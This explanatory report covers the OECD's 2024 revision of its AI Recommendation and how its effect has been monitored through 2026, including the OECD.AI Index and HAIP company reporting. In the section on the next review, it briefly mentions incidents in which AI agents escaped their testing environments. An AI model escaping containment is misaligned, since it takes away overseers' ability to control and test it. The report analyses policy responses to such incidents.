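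**Transparency.** AI actors should now explain a system's capabilities and limitations, and give information about the sources of its data. But the revision may have weakened the position of people harmed by a decision, such as rejected loan applicants. Under the 2019 text, they were to receive plain information on the factors and logic behind the decision so that they could challenge it. The revised text calls for plain information for everyone affected, but only "where feasible and useful". Those harmed should still get enough information to challenge a decision, but the text doesn't expressly require it to be plain. The OECD described these changes as clarifications.

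**Accountability.** The OECD moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 to principle 1.5 because it concluded that they serve all the values-based principles, not only safety. This gave the accountability principle some practical content, which its single sentence of 2019 had lacked. Under the revised principle, AI actors should also practise responsible business conduct and co-operate with suppliers, users and others. The OECD had in mind hardware makers, investors and rights holders, among others. In the lending example, the bank and the developer now have a reason to share information about risks, but still have no rule for dividing the blame between them.

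The list of risks now includes infringements of labour and intellectual property rights. Intellectual property had become a major issue as developers trained generative models on other people's work. The OECD also changed "bias" to "harmful bias" to target bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, rather than every statistical skew.

Under the revised provision 2.3, governments should co-operate so that their rules on AI are "interoperable", meaning compatible enough to deal with common problems even if they differ. The OECD pointed to the growing number of national initiatives. It also described compatibility as central to its own mandate, so the change suits the organisation as well as companies that operate in several countries. The provision also calls for "outcome-based approaches", which set goals and leave some freedom in how to reach them.

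The 2019 text already mentioned protecting natural environments. Principle 1.1 now also includes "environmental sustainability", and provision 2.2 calls for a "sustainable" digital ecosystem. In its report, the OECD discusses the energy, water and emissions involved in computing, and interprets the principle as an endorsement of energy-efficient AI. The Recommendation contains no such detail and no provision for developers to measure or disclose their energy use.

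Smaller additions encourage open science and open-source tools, and list social protection among the ways to support displaced workers.

### What the Council left out

The revised Recommendation places no special duties on developers of the most advanced AI, whether defined by computing power or capability. It sets no point at which a developer should stop training or withhold a model, and it does not require outside testing or the reporting of serious incidents. Like the 2019 version, it does not prohibit any use of AI.

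In their answers to the OECD's questionnaire, some Adherents had recommended examining how well the principles applied to frontier models, the most capable of their time. One thought more work might be needed to establish whether the principles were effective against these models' risks, and wanted further standards and assurance methods. Several said the principles might not be enough without regulation.

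There are reasons to leave such duties out. A numerical threshold would soon be out of date in a text that governments revise only every few years. In its press release, the OECD (2024) presented the principles' general scope as an advantage because it keeps them applicable to new developments. More specific rules were also appearing elsewhere. The G7 had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The drawback is that the Recommendation sets much the same expectations for a company training one of the world's most capable models as for a shop using a simple recommender, apart from general references to role, context and ability to act.

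### The next review, and AI agents

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires the committee to report to the Council within five years of the revision, which makes the deadline May 2029. Later reports must follow at least every ten years. That is a long interval, given that the first definition of AI looked dated in under five years, but the Council could change the definition again before a report is due, as it did in 2023.

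The OECD had not revised the Recommendation again by late 2026; its 2026 copy lists no revision after May 2024. The obvious subject for another revision is AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The OECD has so far dealt with agents in separate papers that do not amend the Recommendation. In February 2026 it published a working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto that defines agents and agentic AI, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (September 2026) draws on interviews about how organisations deploy and govern such systems.

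The Principles may not need amending to cover agents. Agents infer how to produce outputs, and the definition of an AI system already allows for high autonomy. It is less certain that the provisions are specific enough. The OECD's late 2026 article *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* starts from a series of incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. The safety principle applies to such cases because it covers the entire life cycle, including testing. It calls for a means of overriding the agent, but not for containment during tests or for telling anyone when containment fails.

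## The OECD.AI observatory and the evidence of the Recommendation's effect, 2020 to 2026

When the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation, it told the CDEP to write practical guidance, provide a forum for exchanging information and report on progress. The committee has since set up a website, a network of experts and a permanent working party to do this. Through them, it has gathered a lot of information about AI policy, but evidence that the Recommendation changed that policy is harder to find.

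### The observatory, its experts and GPAI

In February 2020 the OECD launched OECD.AI, its online policy observatory, and ONE AI, an informal network of experts from government, business, universities and civil society. OECD.AI publishes national policies, statistics and a catalogue of tools for building trustworthy AI. ONE AI gives advice but cannot make commitments for any government. In 2022 the committee added the Working Party on AI Governance, whose government delegates develop practical guidance and work with the experts through specialised groups.

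The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate initiative of governments and researchers. It formed a partnership with the OECD at a summit in New Delhi in July 2024, and the GPAI name now covers both GPAI's work and the OECD members' work on AI. Countries take part as equals, the OECD secretariat supports the partnership, and GPAI keeps its expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the newest members when the partnership's council met in February 2026, according to GPAI (2026).

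GPAI describes its mission as grounded in the OECD AI Principles, but its members need not have signed the Recommendation. Neither India, which hosted both the summit and the 2026 meeting, nor Saudi Arabia was on the OECD's list of Adherents in December 2023. The merger therefore gives the OECD a way to work with governments that have not committed to the Recommendation.

### A database that governments fill in

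OECD.AI tracks national policy mainly through a database. Twice a year, the OECD invites a national contact point in each participating jurisdiction to report new AI policies through a structured survey. The contact points describe each initiative and give details such as its budget, target groups and type of policy instrument.

In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. According to the OECD, the 46 Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of them. If every Adherent took part, that is about 18 each, compared with about seven for each of the other 23 jurisdictions. The gap may not be an effect of the Recommendation, because most Adherents are rich countries with large administrations, which would probably have more AI policies to report without it. Each initiative also counts once, whether it is a small grant scheme or a national law.

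The OECD has since replaced the database with its AI Policy Navigator, which it says covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions. The OECD (2025) says its analysts now submit entries alongside the contact points, so some of the growth may come from better collection rather than more policy. The Navigator still has gaps, and the consultancy Oxera (2026) had to add policies by hand when it used the Navigator's data in May 2026 for its own map of AI policies.

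### What the OECD's reviews found

The 2021 evaluation of the committee is the OECD's most formal attempt to judge the committee's impact, but it covers all its work from 2009 to 2020, including privacy and 5G. The Recommendation existed for only about the last year and a half of that period.

The evaluators rated the committee's direct policy impact as "moderate", based on figures from the OECD's own programme reporting. The policymakers they interviewed were more positive, and credited the committee with analysing new trends before most governments did. Overall, the evaluators rated its effectiveness "medium to high", the sixth of nine grades. They singled out the Recommendation as notable, but the impact they cited was the G20 AI Principles, which are also non-binding. The OECD also noted a fall in attendance by officials from national capitals, who are well placed to take the committee's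 ideas back to their ministries.

The 2024 report to the Council covers only the Recommendation. It draws on the policy database, two earlier progress reports and a questionnaire the OECD sent to the Working Party's delegates in December 2023. The OECD found that 41 of the 46 Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, compared with only a few countries that had one in 2017. It also compared the strategies with the ten principles and found that most strategies covered inclusive growth, human-centred values, research and skills. It concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation.

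Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the principles. Japan referred to them when preparing discussions at its AI Strategy Council, and the OECD sees them reflected in the principles that Israel and the United Kingdom have written for all sectors. The US standards agency NIST used the OECD's system for classifying AI in its framework for managing AI risks, although that system came after the Recommendation and is not part of it.

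### Why this is weak evidence of cause

The spread of national AI strategies is weak evidence that the Recommendation had an effect. A few countries had a strategy before the Recommendation existed, and AI was becoming important enough that others would probably have followed anyway. The match between the strategies and the principles is not much better evidence, because the principles are so general and almost any government would include research and skills in its strategy.

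The evidence also comes from interested parties. Governments that promised to do their best to follow the Recommendation supply most of the information on whether they are doing so, and the committee that proposed it writes the assessment. This doesn't make the facts wrong, since whether a strategy exists doesn't depend on who reports it. But nobody in this process has much reason to ask what would have happened without the OECD.

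A citation is better evidence, since it shows that officials knew the text, but they may have cited it to support a policy they had already chosen. Many of these governments had also helped write the principles and could put their existing plans into them, so national plans influenced the principles too.

Researchers could test the Recommendation's effect more directly by comparing drafts of a law from before and after its drafters consulted the principles, or by asking officials which provisions they would have left out without them. Comparing signatories with similar countries that did not sign is harder, because all the OECD's members signed on the same day. The clearest evidence is still the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act, where lawmakers copied distinctive wording from the OECD's definition.

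Assessments of the Recommendation's effect on national policy seem to come mainly from the OECD itself. Governments may not be able to add much, since the OECD found in 2024 that few had any mechanism for evaluating their own AI strategies.

### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD published on 19 February 2026, is meant to make the monitoring more systematic. It combines 28 indicators into five components, one for each of the Recommendation's five provisions for governments. The technical paper by the OECD (2026) divides the calculation into several steps:

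1. Make data from different sources comparable.
2. Estimate missing values.
3. Put the indicators on a common scale, since a sum of money and a percentage cannot be added together.
4. Give each indicator a weight.
5. Combine the weighted figures.

The weights can decide which country ranks higher. Suppose one country scores 80 for research and 40 for skills, while another scores 55 for both. With equal weights, the first country leads by 60 to 55. If skills count double, its average falls to about 53 and the second country leads.

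The OECD offers country profiles so that governments can see their relative strengths and weaknesses. It says it does not intend the Index as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation. It plans to update the Index every year, but warns that the indicators may change between editions, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a country has made progress.

An earlier description of the project, the OECD's *AI Index*, promised a framework based on all ten principles that would inform the 2024 review of the Recommendation. The published Index came out almost two years after that review and covers only the recommendations to governments. An expert group met eight times over two years to develop it, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped pay for it.

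The missing half deals more directly with people's rights. A country could do well on research, computing infrastructure and skills while its banks gave rejected loan applicants no useful explanation. But such transparency is much harder to measure across 38 countries than public spending is.

The Index so far covers only OECD members, all of which are Adherents. It leaves out non-member Adherents and cannot show whether Adherents do better than other countries.

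### Monitoring incidents

OECD.AI also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which tracks events in which AI has caused harm or could have done so. The monitor relies on news reports, so it does not depend on what governments and companies disclose, but it will miss harms that no journalist hears about, such as undetected bias in a lending model. An increase in recorded incidents could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it or that the press is paying more attention. The totals are therefore a poor measure of whether the principles work, though the monitor can help governments see which problems are emerging.

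### Asking companies what they do

The five values-based principles are largely addressed to companies and others that build or use AI, but the Recommendation has no procedure for checking whether they follow the principles. The HAIP reporting framework, named after the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, partly provides one. The G7 began the process in May 2023 in response to generative AI, and later that year agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring the code with the OECD's help. The code builds on the OECD AI Principles, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

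The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process reporting* lists 20 participating organisations from ten countries, including start-ups, research institutes and global technology companies. The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The first version had 39 questions under seven headings, ranging from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content.

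Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) designed it to be simpler for small companies, with separate questions for model developers, application builders and organisations that only deploy AI. It also covers AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and read how they describe it.

### Who reports

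Organisations submitted 25 reports in 2025 and 35 under the new version by 19 November 2026. The OECD lists each one with its country.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, and the OECD (2025) names Google among the first year's participants. Many of the others are far from the frontier of AI, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. France had no reports in 2025 and the most in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. This suggests that government encouragement can substantially increase participation.

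Neither Meta nor xAI reported in 2025. No organisation in the United Kingdom or Italy, both G7 members, has reported in either year. Chinese developers are also absent, and the rules appear to exclude them, because an organisation must be based in an OECD or GPAI member country or in the territory of an Adherent. The scheme therefore has no reports from the companies that develop many of the most widely used open models.

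More than 50 organisations pledged to report when version 2.0 came out, but fewer than half of those the OECD named had done so by 19 November. Mistral AI, one of Europe's best-known model developers, had pledged but had no report listed. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which had both reported in April 2025 and promised to do so again, had no new reports listed either. The missing reports may still appear, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

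### Whether anyone checks

OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. Organisations attest to the truth of their own answers, which the staff do not verify. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

As a sanction, the OECD may remove an organisation from its page of participants for failing to report for over a year, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. But the rules don't make anyone responsible for finding inaccuracies. A company that is removed also loses little beyond some publicity, and one that never reports risks even less.

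Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined the first round from outside the OECD. They read 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages each, collected 110 survey responses from people working on AI and its governance, and interviewed some of those involved. Most of the answers in the reports were "high-level and difficult to verify", and many did not distinguish a company's current practices from its plans. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results.

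The questionnaire was part of the problem because many of its questions were only about whether an organisation did something, which invited a general yes. Some large developers replied with links to their own policy documents, so the companies under the most public scrutiny did not always give the most detail. Version 2.0 makes the answers easier to compare, as the study recommended, but not easier to verify.

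Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the framework had submitted a report, so knowing the scheme well was evidently not enough to make an organisation take part. Companies may also have reason to resist closer comparison, since it could expose their weaknesses. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring the reports, the participants they consulted objected.

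The best evidence that reporting changes anything comes from inside the companies. *Reporting Framework*, a page from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications promoting the scheme, mentions participants who found that it helped them build skills and co-ordinate their work. Bogen and colleagues similarly describe it as a useful way for organisations to clarify who is responsible for what and find gaps in their policies. These benefits are plausible, but they are the participants' own accounts and do not show that any AI system became safer.

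### What companies report about agents

OECD staff have begun to publish findings from the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, introduces the new questionnaire as a source of evidence on how organisations put commitments into practice. *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, gives the first detailed figures on AI agents.

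Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these report specific practices for identifying agents' risks, and 16 describe how they account for agents when managing risk over the life cycle, which is part of the Recommendation's accountability principle. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. One very small company does this by examining what each tool could do without human action.

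The last figure is the most worrying, because the same model can be harmless when it only drafts text and dangerous when it can send payments, so an assessment of the model alone may miss the main risk. Some organisations may do more than they reported. But they volunteered to report and knew that the public would read their answers, and companies that did not report could well be doing less.

### Adherents and governments' attitudes

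Formal support for the Recommendation has grown slowly from a high base. It had 42 Adherents in May 2019, and the OECD counted 46 in December 2023, eight of them non-members. The European Union had joined by August 2024, bringing the total to at least 47. The six G20 countries that did not sign in 2019, including China, were still not on the December 2023 list.

Looser forms of support have spread further. By January 2026, 57 countries belonged to the HAIP Friends Group, which backs the aims of the Hiroshima process. Membership does not oblige a country's companies to report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that these governments could consider good reports when they buy or fund AI, which would give companies a stronger reason to take part.

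At the GPAI meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, ministers and heads of delegation praised the partnership's "growing relevance and influence". They also asked for wider participation in HAIP reporting and more work on agents. Their praise is weak evidence of the partnership's influence, because it comes from a diplomatic text and the ministers run the partnership themselves.

The US government's view of this work is harder to determine. The United States belongs to both the OECD and GPAI, but the New Delhi statement gives only the participants' joint views. American companies' reports don't show the government's view either, because the companies themselves chose to file them.
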